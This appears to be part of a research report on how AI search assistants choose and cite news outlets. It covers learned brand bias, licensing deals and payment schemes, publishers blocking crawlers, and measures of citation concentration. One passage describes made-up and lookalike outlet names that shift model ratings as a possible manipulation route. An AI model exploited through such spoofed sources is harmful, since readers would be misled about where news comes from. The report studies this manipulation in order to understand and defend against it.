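Song and colleagues showed how such a habit can form. They invented pairs of shops and trained three models to choose the better of two products. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training cases, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time even when both products met the request equally well. They had learned a real pattern in the training data but applied it where it didn't help. When each shop had the better product half the time, no preference developed. This balanced training also reduced an existing preference for Amazon to about 50%.

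To tell whether a model's trust in a news outlet is justified or comes from familiarity, a developer would have to include famous outlets with poor accuracy records and obscure ones with good records in the test. If the trust is justified, the model should prefer outlets with better records, and the outlet's name should matter less as the model reads more of the article. None of these studies ran that test on real news outlets.

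### Names that only look reputable

If a model prefers an outlet's name, someone has a reason to imitate it. Park and Kim made up outlets by combining parts of real names, such as "Millennial Times", and asked GPT-4.1 to invent others. These outlets had no track record, but their names still changed how models rated the articles' political leaning. One set of right-sounding names moved Qwen2.5-72B's ratings by an average of 0.45 on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right).

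Models can also fail to recognise an outlet's genuine handle. Khan and colleagues report that GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% of the time under its real handle on X, @apfactcheck. A fake account with a more obvious name might do better than the real one. Dai and colleagues warn that publishers could put out partisan material under the name of an outlet the models favour.

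Lookalike domains are a plausible form of attack, because the web address accounted for most of the models' preference in the shopping and hotel searches. These studies don't show anyone fooling a live assistant this way. An assistant could easily use ordinary software to check addresses against a register of publishers' genuine domains before passing the results to the model.

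## What publisher licensing agreements provide

An outlet doesn't need a contract to appear in an assistant's answers. ChatGPT can search and cite any site that doesn't block OpenAI's crawler. In January 2026 Varun Shetty, OpenAI's vice president of media partnerships, told publishers they could leave ChatGPT search by editing robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers. As Arnould reported in *OpenAI’s 2026* (2026), Shetty added that allowing the search crawler lets OpenAI display a publisher's content but not train on it. ChatGPT can therefore cite the regional weekly on the rail strike without paying it, so a licensing agreement has to give OpenAI more than the ability to cite an outlet.

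### What the money buys

An AI company may buy the right to train models on a publisher's archive, permission to summarise and quote current articles (sometimes including those behind a paywall), or a direct feed of new articles. The publisher gets money and usually attribution and links. Agreements also commonly let publishers build products with the AI company's technology, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026), a tracker of deals and lawsuits for the trade publication Press Gazette.

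News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, signed the best-known of these agreements with OpenAI in 2024. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) puts it at $250 million over five years. The Journal reported at the time that the total included credits for using OpenAI's technology, so the cash is less than $250 million. The deal still brings in a lot of profit because the articles already exist, and Rob Kelly, who compiled the list of 99 deals, calls such income "gravy".

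By Kelly's count, the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, and roughly 40% to 50% of deals now emphasise it. These figures aren't directly comparable, since a deal can include training without emphasising it. But Kelly sees the money moving towards the use of articles when an assistant answers a question, which is the part of a deal most likely to affect source selection.

Some agreements also end lawsuits. Tobitt reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its case against OpenAI by signing a commercial deal. OpenAI has faced around a dozen claims since the end of 2023. A dispute may affect what readers get while it lasts. When a writer for Poynter (2024), a journalism institute, asked ChatGPT for articles from the South Florida Sun Sentinel, it replied that it couldn't provide direct excerpts because of legal proceedings. The writer got similar replies about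 The New York Times, which was also suing, though a model's explanation of its own behaviour doesn't prove that the company has such a rule.

### What the agreements say about prominence

The contracts are private, so public information about them comes mostly from announcements. OpenAI's December 2023 agreement with Axel Springer, the German owner of Politico and Bild, lets ChatGPT summarise selected articles, including some that readers would otherwise pay for, with attribution and links. OpenAI (2025) described its agreement with the Washington Post in similar terms, saying that ChatGPT shows summaries, quotes and links "in response to relevant questions". The New York Times's 2025 agreement with Amazon covers AI training as well as summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa.

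These descriptions include a promise of display, but not of a higher ranking. They also leave the AI company to decide when a question is relevant to the Post and whether another outlet's article is more relevant.

In May 2024 the trade magazine Adweek obtained a leaked pitch deck for what OpenAI called its Preferred Publisher Program. According to The Decoder, the deck offered selected outlets more prominent display in ChatGPT and payments based partly on how many people viewed their content. *From ChatGPT to Gemini*, a collection of news items on AI, adds that the benefits included "priority placement" and more prominent links. OpenAI said Adweek's report contained "mischaracterizations and outdated information", but didn't say which parts were wrong.

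When ChatGPT search launched that autumn, OpenAI's Adam Fry told Poynter that partners would not automatically get higher priority in queries. That rules out a boost for every partner on every question, but "automatically" leaves room for a boost on some questions, or for a partner's link to look more attractive once ChatGPT has chosen it. Most of the hundred links that the Poynter writer's searches returned on one day were partners' links, but it would take much better evidence to show whether deals raise citations.

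Perplexity mainly offered publishers revenue. Under its first programme, announced in July 2024 after a month of theft accusations in headlines (as Nieman Lab noted), publishers were to receive a share of the advertising income from answers that used their work. Perplexity later removed advertising from its product because it worried about users' trust, according to Tobitt (2026), in *OpenAI not planning to share advertising revenue with publishers*. Publishers then had no advertising income to share in, at least under the original arrangement.

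In August 2025 Perplexity offered a replacement, a subscription called Comet Plus. Participating publishers get 80% of the fees, and Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025) reports that the company initially set aside $42.5 million. Publishers could still receive very little if few people subscribe.

### From lump sums to payment by use

Most early deals were negotiated individually for large sums, and some still are. Tobitt's tracker lists an agreement under which Meta pays News Corp up to $50 million a year, and *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports another multi-year deal from November 2026. But *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) argues that such agreements are slowing down. One publishing executive said at a London meeting that talks with AI companies had almost stopped.

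Publishers were first paid by volume for crawling. The software company TollBit let them charge a bot for each visit, and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, introduced a similar system in 2025. In July 2026 Cloudflare switched to charging only when content contributes to an answer, with Ceramic.ai and You.com as its first partners. Microsoft is testing a similar model in its marketplace for publishers' content. Reach, which owns the Mirror and the Express, has a usage-based deal with Amazon.

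Whether a publisher is paid per crawl or per use makes a large difference to its revenue. Pachal cites research by AirOps, a software vendor, in which about 15% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved made it into its answers. If that rate held for a paying customer, a publisher switching from payment per crawl to payment per use would have to charge nearly seven times as much for each use to earn the same amount. The switch would also move risk from the AI company to the publisher, which would no longer be paid for pages the company retrieves but doesn't use.

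*Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) describes an "AI contribution pilot" that pays publishers when their content "significantly" contributes to an answer in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode. As of September 2026, the test included about 100 digital publishers, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. Participating publishers see a monthly sum in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners, but no breakdown of which articles earned it. One person called the scheme "quite black box", which seems fair, since Google decides which pages to use, how much each contributed and what that contribution is worth.

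The other programme, the News AI pilot, had grown to 400 publications by 15 October 2026, according to Google's *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026) describes payments for delivering content and for using it to develop new AI features. These payments seem closer to a supply contract than to a fee for appearing in an answer, so the 400 publications shouldn't count as outlets that Google pays by citation.

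A third approach is collective licensing. A collective management organisation licenses content for many rights holders and divides the income among them, as News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101 Handout* (2025) explains. ASCAP does this for American songwriters. The Internet Licensing Collective, formerly known as RSL, launched in November 2026 with more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms. Its first customer was Yahoo, for an answer engine called Scout, according to Schwartz's *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (2026). Publishers that join can still sell their content elsewhere. The collective appeals to AI companies because it spares them from negotiating separate deals, which one of the organisers, speaking to WAN-IFRA for *RSL’s AI use compensation plan for news* (2026), put at 100,000.

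Yahoo pays a blanket fee tied to revenue, and the collective divides it according to use. Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, reports that the collective's co-founder Doug Leeds wouldn't disclose the amount. Each publisher's share depends partly on whether the answer credits it. In an example that Deck (2026) quotes from the article, a publisher whose work an AI product uses to check a fact might get less than one whose election results it displays and credits. The rule is defensible, but under it a newspaper whose careful reporting stops an assistant from repeating a falsehood would earn less than one that supplies a quotable table.

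OpenAI has not taken part in most of these arrangements. Arnould reports that in January Shetty ruled out content marketplaces and payment per crawl for the time being. Tobitt reports that in June Shetty answered "Not at this point" when asked about sharing revenue from the advertisements that ChatGPT now carries.

### Whether a meter favours cheap sources

How a company pays determines whether citing a particular outlet costs it anything extra.

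| How the company pays | Example | Cost to the company of using one more article |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum for several years | News Corp and OpenAI, as reported | None |
| Share of revenue, divided among publishers | Comet Plus; Yahoo's licence | None, though other publishers then get less |
| Price for each use | Cloudflare's programme | The price of that use |
| Payment for contribution, as judged by the company | Google's contribution pilot | Unknown |

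Only a price for each use clearly gives a company a reason to choose the cheaper article. Suppose a reranker scores a news agency's report on the rail strike at 0.80 and a free rewrite at 0.75, and the agency charges one cent per use. If the engineers subtract 0.1 for every cent an article costs, the report's score falls to 0.70 and the rewrite ranks higher. Any penalty of more than 0.05 for each cent would have the same effect.

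An AI search assistant could come to favor free articles without anyone writing a rule to do so. AI companies test product changes on some users and compare the results. If a version that happens to use more free articles costs less and satisfies users just as well, the company will probably keep it. Users may not notice if the sources are worse, since in the Icelandic test, answers with poor sources read about as well as the others.

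An assistant can sometimes get the same article more cheaply from a data broker. Pachal describes a growing trade in which brokers crawl websites and sell the text to AI developers. One broker, Exa, charges $1 for 1,000 full pages. If an assistant retrieved 1,000 pages and paid publishers a cent for each of the 150 it used, it would owe them $1.50, more than Exa charges for all 1,000. Jonathan Roberts of the magazine publisher People Inc. complains that brokers "take content from the internet for free and sell it for money". When an assistant gets an article from a broker, the publisher may receive nothing, even if the answer cites it.

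If licensees paid only for sources they visibly credited, they would also have an incentive to use an expensive article and credit a free one instead. The collective's rules partly address this by requiring some payment for uncredited use. But this depends on licensees reporting that use honestly, because outsiders can rarely tell which retrieved pages influenced an answer.

None of the reporting on these programmes describes an assistant favouring cheaper outlets. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since the prices are private and most of the programmes are less than a year old. In the closest case, which concerns search suppliers, RESONEO's co-founder only inferred that OpenAI uses its own index for free users to save money. A publisher could test for price-based favouring by randomly splitting its articles into two halves, charging a different price for each half, and comparing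 how often an assistant cites them.

Commercial terms can also have the opposite effect. Yelp's agreement with OpenAI includes a button for requesting a quote, so a question about plumbers can produce a customer for Yelp. Shetty has said that selling newspaper subscriptions inside ChatGPT is "not out of the realm of possibility". If OpenAI took a commission on those sales, it would have a reason to cite outlets that sell subscriptions, and free sites would lose their advantage.

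### Articles that arrive without a crawler

An assistant's index can include an ordinary website's content only after a crawler has collected it. According to Jérôme Salomon of Oncrawl, whose findings RESONEO published, OpenAI's partners can send articles directly to the company through an interface, so ChatGPT can use them before any crawler has visited. Crawlers visit these articles later, but less often than articles that were first collected by crawling.

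This could matter a good deal for breaking news. If a licensed agency and the unlicensed weekly both report at nine o'clock that the union has called off the strike, the agency's story could be available to ChatGPT almost at once through the feed, while the weekly's would be available only after the crawler found it. The agency would have this head start even if no one raised its ranking.

Reuters appeared 120 times in RESONEO's ChatGPT captures, more than any other news domain. But in OpenAI's developer interface, ten requests aimed at Reuters returned none of its pages, and 47 searches that the model restricted to reuters.com returned nothing, although other Reuters domains appeared normally. RESONEO concludes that the articles come from a direct feed that only the consumer product can use. That would explain the difference, but so would a rule blocking reuters.com in the developer interface.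 Salomon's description of the partner interface is better evidence that feeds exist.

One publisher can also supply ChatGPT by both routes. In a capture from 30 July 2026, Le Monde appeared seven times as news, with a 180-word summary, and once as an ordinary search result, with a 32-word snippet. RESONEO interprets "news" as meaning that the publisher pushed the article and "search" as meaning that a crawler collected it. If so, the label indicates how ChatGPT received an article rather than the article's subject.

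Publishers often check their server logs for visits from OpenAI's crawlers to judge whether ChatGPT is using their work. These logs are less informative for a partner that sends its articles directly to OpenAI through a feed. The partner might see few visits and wrongly conclude that ChatGPT isn't using its work.

### A word limit for each publisher

OpenAI's developer interface attaches a word limit to each search result. The limit is the same for all results of the same type from the same domain, according to RESONEO, which examined 7,782 results with Salomon.

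| Limit per source | Domains |
|---|---|
| 200 words | The default for the rest of the web |
| 100 words | Eleven domains, including Le Monde, The Wall Street Journal, Politico and Bild |
| 25 words | A mixed group, including The Guardian, The Washington Post, Bloomberg, ESPN and Der Spiegel |

A ChatGPT system prompt that RESONEO extracted and published in March instructed the model to paraphrase no more than a stated number of words from any one source, 200 by default, and to keep direct quotations to 25 words. The paraphrase limit applies to each source separately, so an answer citing three sites with the default limit could contain 600 words of paraphrase.

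All eleven domains in the 100-word group belong to known licensees of OpenAI. RESONEO infers that the limit comes from their contracts, and calls its table of limits a map of those contracts "measured from the outside". The inference is reasonable for the 100-word group, since it's very unlikely that eleven domains picked at random would all have deals. But nobody outside the companies has seen a contract containing the limit, and OpenAI could have set it as its own policy for some partners.

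The 25-word group makes it doubtful that word limits generally match licensing agreements, because it includes both publishers that have agreements with OpenAI, such as The Guardian and The Washington Post, and publishers that don't. RESONEO checked whether these sites' robots.txt files explained the limit and found counter-examples in both directions. Le Monde is in the 100-word group but supplied 180-word summaries as news in the consumer product, so the limits may vary between the two channels.

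If the limits do come from contracts, a deal can restrict a publisher's exposure as well as increase it. ChatGPT may paraphrase twice as much of an unlicensed blog as of the Journal. A publisher could easily want that, because a reader who gets only a hundred words has more reason to open the article. But it could make the answer worse, because a model that can use only a hundred words from the best report on a complicated pay dispute may fill out its account with two hundred from a weaker one.

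Apart from this limit, RESONEO found no sign that ChatGPT's index treats licensees' pages differently from other pages. Search Engine Journal notes that this supports a correction by Suganthan, who initially thought the index was largely closed to smaller sites.

### Who is left without an agreement

OpenAI's partners are mostly large companies in rich countries. When it announced its agreement with Axios in January 2025, OpenAI said it had partnered with nearly 20 media organisations, which had more than 160 outlets in over 20 languages. A later list by the marketing agency Foundation has 21 partners, with ten in North America, eight in Europe (including Italy's GEDI, whose deal is unconfirmed), two in India and one in Brazil. The list has no partner based in Africa, the Middle East or East Asia, although some of the larger groups own outlets outside their home regions. Of the fourteen licensees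 that Tobitt names, eleven publish mainly in English.

Shetty told publishers in Marseille in June 2026 that OpenAI had looked at "priority markets", where many people used ChatGPT, and secured a few trusted publishers in each before launching search there. It also preferred publishers that wanted to build its technology into their own organisations. That is an understandable way to launch a product, but a newspaper's chances of a deal depended on where ChatGPT was popular and on whether the newspaper wanted to be OpenAI's customer, neither of which is a good measure of its reporting.

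Licensing agreements also serve local news poorly. OpenAI paid for Axios to open newsrooms in cities including Boulder, Colorado, and Huntsville, Alabama. But Axios is a national company, and many existing local papers have no deal. The regional newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital are suing OpenAI instead.

Kelly thinks that medium-sized publishers are in the worst position. They lack the lawyers that large publishers have, and they have less to gain from exposure than small publishers, which mostly want people to discover them. Google's contribution pilot may suit medium-sized publishers better, since Davies and Guaglione report that it has appealed more to small and mid-sized publishers than to large ones. Publishers can join without negotiating, but they have no say in the price.

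A sale can also make it unclear whether an outlet's agreement still applies. Foundation notes that Vox Media has sold its brands to two buyers, and that neither has said whether the OpenAI deal carries over.

Collective licensing is the most promising route for an outlet like the regional weekly, which could join a collective without hiring a lawyer. Publishers in small languages might also benefit, because a collective can bargain for a whole country's press, although an AI company can refuse to sign. Danish publishers already have such a collective, which Tobitt's tracker lists among the organisations suing OpenAI.

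## Whether licensing or blocking changes who is cited

AI companies mostly sign well-known publishers, which produce a lot of articles, rank well in search and have names that language models may already be more likely to cite. ChatGPT would probably cite many of them often even without a contract. So even if licensed outlets get more citations than unlicensed ones, the deals may have had no effect on who is cited.

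To find out what a deal does, a researcher could record how often an assistant cites an outlet before and after the deal takes effect, and do the same for similar outlets that didn't sign. The effect of the deal is then

(licensed outlet after − before) − (similar outlets after − before)

Suppose ChatGPT cites a news agency in 8% of its answers about rail disputes before the agency signs a licensing deal and in 14% afterwards. If the rate for similar agencies without a deal rises from 8% to 12% over the same months because ChatGPT has started adding more links, the deal accounts for only two of the six percentage points gained.

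The comparison outlets are essential because citation rates can change for reasons unrelated to any one site. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) tracked how often Google's AI Overviews cited large sites on the same searches before and after 31 August 2026. Amazon's citation rate fell from 60% to 25% by the first week of September. eBay's and Home Depot's fell just as far, which suggests that Google had changed how it chose sources. If Amazon had ended a contract with Google that week, anyone looking only at Amazon could have blamed the drop on the end of the contract.

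A publisher that signs a licensing deal may also stop blocking the AI company's crawler. Its citations could then rise from almost nothing, but lifting the block without a deal might have had the same effect. A good study would therefore include some outlets that lifted a block without signing a deal.

No published study appears to make this comparison for licensing deals. Such a study should be feasible, since companies announce many of their deals and monitoring firms already collect citations in bulk.

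### The gap in ChatGPT's citations

The largest comparison so far is OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (August 2026). The two companies matched 129.3 million citations, collected from seven AI products in June 2026, against 91 deals covering 314 publisher domains. On ChatGPT, news pages from publishers with an OpenAI deal averaged 10.2 citations, 48% more than the 6.9 for pages from unlicensed publishers. In AI Overviews, Google's licensees did slightly worse than unlicensed publishers. On Perplexity, the company's licensees did about as well as unlicensed publishers.

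A 48% lead proves little about the effect of licensing, because publishers that get deals can have a bigger lead on a platform whose owner didn't sign the deal. On Microsoft's Copilot, publishers that had signed with OpenAI, Amazon, Meta or Perplexity got between 61% and 85% more citations per page than unlicensed ones. OtterlyAI and PressRanger attribute this to the publishers' size, which is surely part of the reason.

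Publishers that signed only with OpenAI provide better evidence that licensing increases citations. They had 112% more citations per page than unlicensed publishers on ChatGPT, but only 45% more on the other platforms. If general prominence accounts for the 45%, ChatGPT still cites them about 46% more than their prominence would explain (2.12 / 1.45 = 1.46). This is a decent partial control, because prominence should help a publisher on every platform. But ChatGPT might favour these publishers for reasons other than licensing. For instance, OpenAI looked for partners in countries where many people used ChatGPT, so its partners may just cover what those people ask about.

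The measure also ignores pages that ChatGPT never cites, because it counts citations per cited page. A publisher with a single page cited ten times scores higher than one with a thousand pages cited five times each. The companies say they validated the ChatGPT result by comparing each licensed publisher with unlicensed ones of similar citation volume. If "volume" means total citations on ChatGPT, this check can't show that a deal increases that total, because the publishers were matched to have similar totals. A higher average per cited page would only mean that the licensed publisher's citations go to fewer pages.

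Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds* that PressRanger and OtterlyAI haven't published how they chose the comparable publishers. Both companies also sell related products. PressRanger distributes press releases, and OtterlyAI monitors how often AI search mentions its clients. The companies acknowledge that one month of data shows an association, not a cause, but they also write that OpenAI "visibly rewards" its licensees.

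The study also provides little evidence about news reporting. Best-of lists, buying guides, money advice and product reviews received 58.8% of the citations to licensed publishers, while dated news articles received 5.1%. A deal that gets a technology site's software reviews cited more often may not do the same for a newspaper's report on a strike.

RESONEO's captures from July 2026 suggest otherwise, but on a narrower question. Apart from its word limits, ChatGPT's own index treated partners' pages much like everyone else's, so a deal doesn't seem to give the model a longer or newer version of an article. However, RESONEO didn't compare how often ChatGPT cited the two groups, and a reranker could rank partners higher without changing the text of any result.

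### More clicks for each page fetched

Publishers with OpenAI deals also get more visitors from ChatGPT per page it fetches. TollBit (2025) reported that AI products overall sent sites one visitor for every 135 page fetches in the second quarter of 2025. Buttle (2025), in *Publishers with AI licensing deals have seven times the clickthrough rate*, used TollBit's data to report that this rate for ChatGPT was almost seven times as high for OpenAI's licensees as for other publishers.

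Rates have since fallen for everyone. According to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*, the rate for publishers with deals dropped from 8.8% in the first quarter of 2025 to 1.33% in the fourth. TollBit (2026) gives 0.27% for publishers without deals, so the licensed rate was still about five times as high, assuming that both figures cover the same AI products. TollBit's figures therefore don't support the claim in Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) that the advantage of having a deal had "essentially evaporated" by the end of 2025.

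Partners may have a higher click-through rate because ChatGPT displays their links more prominently, not because it cites them more often. TollBit suggests that AI companies put partners' names and logos at the front of citation lists, and Buttle describes large feature boxes that appear for some questions. Readers may also be more willing to click on a name they know, and TollBit doesn't describe comparing licensed publishers with similar unlicensed ones.

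Part of the gap could come from ChatGPT's page cache, which serves one copy to all users for about half an hour. If ten people ask about a famous newspaper's article in that time and one person asks about an article in the regional weekly, ChatGPT fetches each article once. The newspaper would then get ten times as many clicks per fetch, even if ChatGPT treated the two outlets identically, because ten times as many people could click. Articles that partners send through a feed may need no fetch, which would raise partners' clicks per fetch further.

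### Whether deals make citations more accurate

In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search tools could identify news articles. Its researchers chose ten articles from each of twenty publishers, gave eight tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the Columbia Journalism Review that March, reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly.

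Licensing deals did not guarantee correct citations. Time, which had agreements with OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers whose articles the tools identified best. Hearst, which owns the San Francisco Chronicle, also had a deal with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the newspaper and did not link to that article. Perplexity Pro linked to republished copies of three of the ten articles from its partner the Texas Tribune.

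These results are out of date because the tools tested are several generations old. The researchers also ran each query only once, and they tested whether a tool could find one particular article, not which outlets it selects when several are available.

A year later, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results on a different task. Over two weeks in February 2026, the researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the latest BBC stories in six languages. Four of the systems, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet, got more than 90% right, and GPT-5 got 85%. The multiple-choice format raised the scores, which fell by 16–17% on average when the researchers removed the answer options in a one-day check. Because every question came from the BBC, the study can't show whether licensing deals now improve accuracy.

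The models' accuracy depended heavily on search. In a separate test, they picked the right option 51% to 61% of the time with search off and 89% to 97% of the time with it on. More than 70% of the errors came from retrieving the wrong source or finding nothing relevant. Suzgun and colleagues also note that a chatbot whose maker has more freedom to crawl the BBC would have an advantage in their test. A publisher that blocks a company's crawlers may therefore make that company's assistant less accurate about the publisher's stories.

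### How a publisher refuses

A publisher that wants to keep AI companies out usually starts with robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) dates the use of such files to 1994. The file is only a request, and CJR describes the standard as widely accepted but not legally binding.

Companies use different crawlers and controls for different purposes, so a publisher can easily block the wrong one.

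| What the site blocks or switches on | What this is meant to prevent | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Collection of text to train OpenAI's models | ChatGPT can find and cite the site |
| OAI-SearchBot | Collection of pages for OpenAI's search index | ChatGPT can cite copies on other sites |
| ChatGPT-User | Opening a page when a user or the model requests it | A snippet can remain in the index |
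| Google-Extended | Use in training Gemini or as a source for its answers | AI Overviews can cite the site |
| Googlebot | Crawling for Google Search, including AI Overviews | The site loses its search traffic |
| Google's generative AI setting | Use in AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI features in Discover | The site stays in ordinary search results |

Liu cites research by Yu-Kai Lin, who found that news sites fall in traffic rankings when they block OpenAI's search crawler but not when they block its training crawler.

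Until 2026, a site could leave AI Overviews only in ways that also reduced its search traffic. Google introduced its opt-out setting after an order from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, and opened it to all websites on 31 August. Zyppy, a search consultancy, used the setting for most of September. Shortly before, AI Overviews had cited Zyppy on six of the ten results pages where it ranked in the top ten. During the trial, they cited it on none of seven such pages. This is good evidence that opting out can change who gets cited, though it comes from one small site.

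Almost no other sites seem to have followed Zyppy. Among sites that block AI crawlers and had enough citations to check, AI Overviews still cited more than 99.5% a week after the setting became available. Liu found no sign that many had left by mid-November. One likely reason is that a citation brings some clicks, and a site that leaves gives up its place to a competitor.

Crawlers also don't always comply with robots.txt. According to TollBit data reported by Digiday, 30% of AI bots' fetches in the fourth quarter of 2025 violated a site's instructions, as did 42% of ChatGPT-User's. TollBit sells products for controlling these bots, so it benefits from alarming figures.

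Even if crawlers obeyed every block, an AI assistant could still cite a copy of a blocked article on another site. USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but in the Tow Center's test, ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a USA Today article instead of the original.

### The BBC's uneven absence

Whether an AI assistant cites the BBC, the UK's most popular news outlet, depends heavily on the assistant. For *Revealed* (2026), the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, put 100 news questions to four AI products in October and November 2025. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC. Perplexity cited it in 36% of answers, and Google's AI Overviews cited it in 52.5% of the 61 answers they generated.

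The BBC also blocked Perplexity's crawlers, according to *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026), and had threatened in June 2025 to sue the company for using its content. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of evading such blocks with undeclared crawlers. Perplexity replied that it respects robots.txt, but that it also works with outside companies that run crawlers and had changed its agreements with them so that they would respect the file too. Blocking Perplexity's own crawlers would not have stopped it from getting pages through those companies.

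The Guardian, which has a deal with OpenAI, was ChatGPT's top source, appearing in 58% of its answers. It was also Gemini's top source, at 53%, which the OpenAI deal can't explain. ChatGPT and Gemini were the two products without the BBC, so the BBC's refusal may account for some of The Guardian's lead in both. IPPR's test can't show how much, because it covered only 100 questions and included no data from before the deal.

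### Why AI Overviews use fewer pages from sites that block Gemini

In data from December 2025, Grossman and colleagues found 21 large publishers that Gemini never cited, including the BBC, The New York Times, CNN and Reuters. Each appeared in both ordinary Google results and AI Overviews for at least twenty queries, and all 21 blocked Google-Extended.

AI Overviews were also less likely than ordinary search to use pages from sites that block Google-Extended, even though that block doesn't apply to overviews. It looks as if Google might be punishing publishers for withholding their work from Gemini.

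Liu's data make it unlikely that Google penalizes sites for blocking Google-Extended. Before 31 August 2026, when sites that blocked nothing ranked in the top ten, AI Overviews cited them 47.8% of the time, with the weight of very large sites capped. The rate was 42.6% for sites that blocked Google-Extended, but it was almost as low, at 43.5%, for sites that blocked only other AI crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. Google has no obvious reason to penalize sites for blocking OpenAI, so most of the gap probably comes from something else that blocking sites have in common, such as their subject matter or how they present their articles.

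### When a refusal looks like a developer's choice

Suppose ChatGPT never cites a regional weekly in its answers about a rail strike. The weekly may have blocked OAI-SearchBot, or OpenAI's ranking may have placed its articles too low to be cited. A reader would see the same answer and the same links in both cases.

Checking the weekly's robots.txt file would help but wouldn't settle the matter. A paper that blocks the crawler might have ranked too low to appear anyway. A block also isn't always an editor's decision. Of the 14,638 sites in Liu's sample that block Google-Extended, about 9,200 do so through a Cloudflare service that blocks a list of AI crawlers with one click. Whoever runs the weekly's website might have switched it on to reduce server load, without thinking about whether ChatGPT would cite the paper.

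The weekly could test whether its block keeps it from being cited by lifting the block for a few months while similar papers kept theirs. If its citations rose no more than theirs, the block probably wasn't the reason. Outside auditors can't run that experiment, but they can report results separately for outlets that block. Otherwise, if an audit finds few public broadcasters in ChatGPT's answers, the BBC's refusal may be most of the reason.

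Even when a publisher clearly refuses access, the developer still affects whether that publisher is cited. The developer decides whether to honour the block, whether to buy results from a supplier that ignores it, and whether to offer the publisher terms it would accept. For example, the BBC's absence from ChatGPT depended on OpenAI's compliance as well as the BBC's wishes.

Liu cites two 2026 studies which found that reputable news sites block AI crawlers several times as often as sites that publish misinformation do. An assistant that honoured every block and had no preference among the remaining outlets would therefore have a worse selection of sources than the open web offers. A licensing agreement that led a reputable outlet to lift its block could improve that selection, even if the ranking system gave partners no advantage.

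## How concentrated citations are among a few outlets

If an assistant's ranking system, language model and contracts all favour well-known names, a few outlets should get most of its citations, and researchers have found roughly that. But people also get most of their news from a few outlets, so the important question is whether citations are more concentrated than reading or ordinary search results.

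### Measuring concentration

The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition regulators use to assess mergers. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index runs from near 0, when many small outlets share the market, to 10,000, when one outlet has all of it.

| Outlet | Share of traffic | Squared | Share of citations | Squared |
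|---|---|---|---|---|
| News agency | 40% | 1,600 | 60% | 3,600 |
| National newspaper | 30% | 900 | 25% | 625 |
| Broadcaster | 20% | 400 | 10% | 100 |
| Regional weekly | 10% | 100 | 5% | 25 |
| HHI | | 3,000 | | 4,350 |

Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of outlets, which is how many equal-sized outlets would produce the same HHI. The effective number is 3.3 for traffic and 2.3 for citations. Measured by HHI, citations are 1.45 times as concentrated as traffic (4,350 / 3,000).

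Some studies use the Gini coefficient instead, which runs from 0, when every outlet has the same number of citations, to 1, when one outlet has nearly all of them. It is very sensitive to outlets with few citations. If four outlets have 400, 300, 200 and 100 citations, the Gini coefficient is 0.25. Adding four blogs with one citation each raises it to 0.62, while the HHI falls only from 3,000 to 2,976. Gini figures from studies that cover different numbers of outlets therefore aren't comparable.

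### How the assistants differ

Yang's 366,087 links came from AI Search Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same question. The data covered more than 65,000 responses from 12 models made by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. News links made up 9% of the total and went to 1,795 outlets.

| News citations, March to May 2025 | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-cited domain | reuters.com, 22.8% | indiatimes.com, 4.3% | bbc.com, 3.2% |
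| Share of the 20 most-cited | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Number of news outlets cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

All three companies' citations look very unequal by the Gini coefficient. Perplexity's look more unequal than Google's, even though Perplexity's top 20 outlets had a smaller share of its citations. Yang attributes this to the many outlets that Perplexity cited only once or twice.

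The companies differ much more on the HHI, which shows that heavy concentration in spring 2025 was mainly at OpenAI. Calculated from the shares Yang lists, OpenAI's HHI is about 800, equivalent to 12 equally cited outlets. Google's was at most about 125, equivalent to at least 80 outlets, and Perplexity's was at most about 105, equivalent to over 90.

Two news agencies, Reuters and the Associated Press, received 35% of OpenAI's news citations. This share overstates how narrow the selection is, because newspapers everywhere print agency copy and many readers would have got the same reporting under another name. Several other outlets in OpenAI's top 20 had contracts with the company, including Axios, Time and Le Monde. By the ratings that Hause Lin and colleagues compiled, high-quality outlets received 96.2% of OpenAI's news citations, compared with 92.2% of Google's and 89.7% of Perplexity's.

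Users seem unlikely to push companies to cite a wider range of outlets. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, Yang found that people preferred longer answers, but found no significant link between which answer they preferred and how much news it cited or how good the outlets were.

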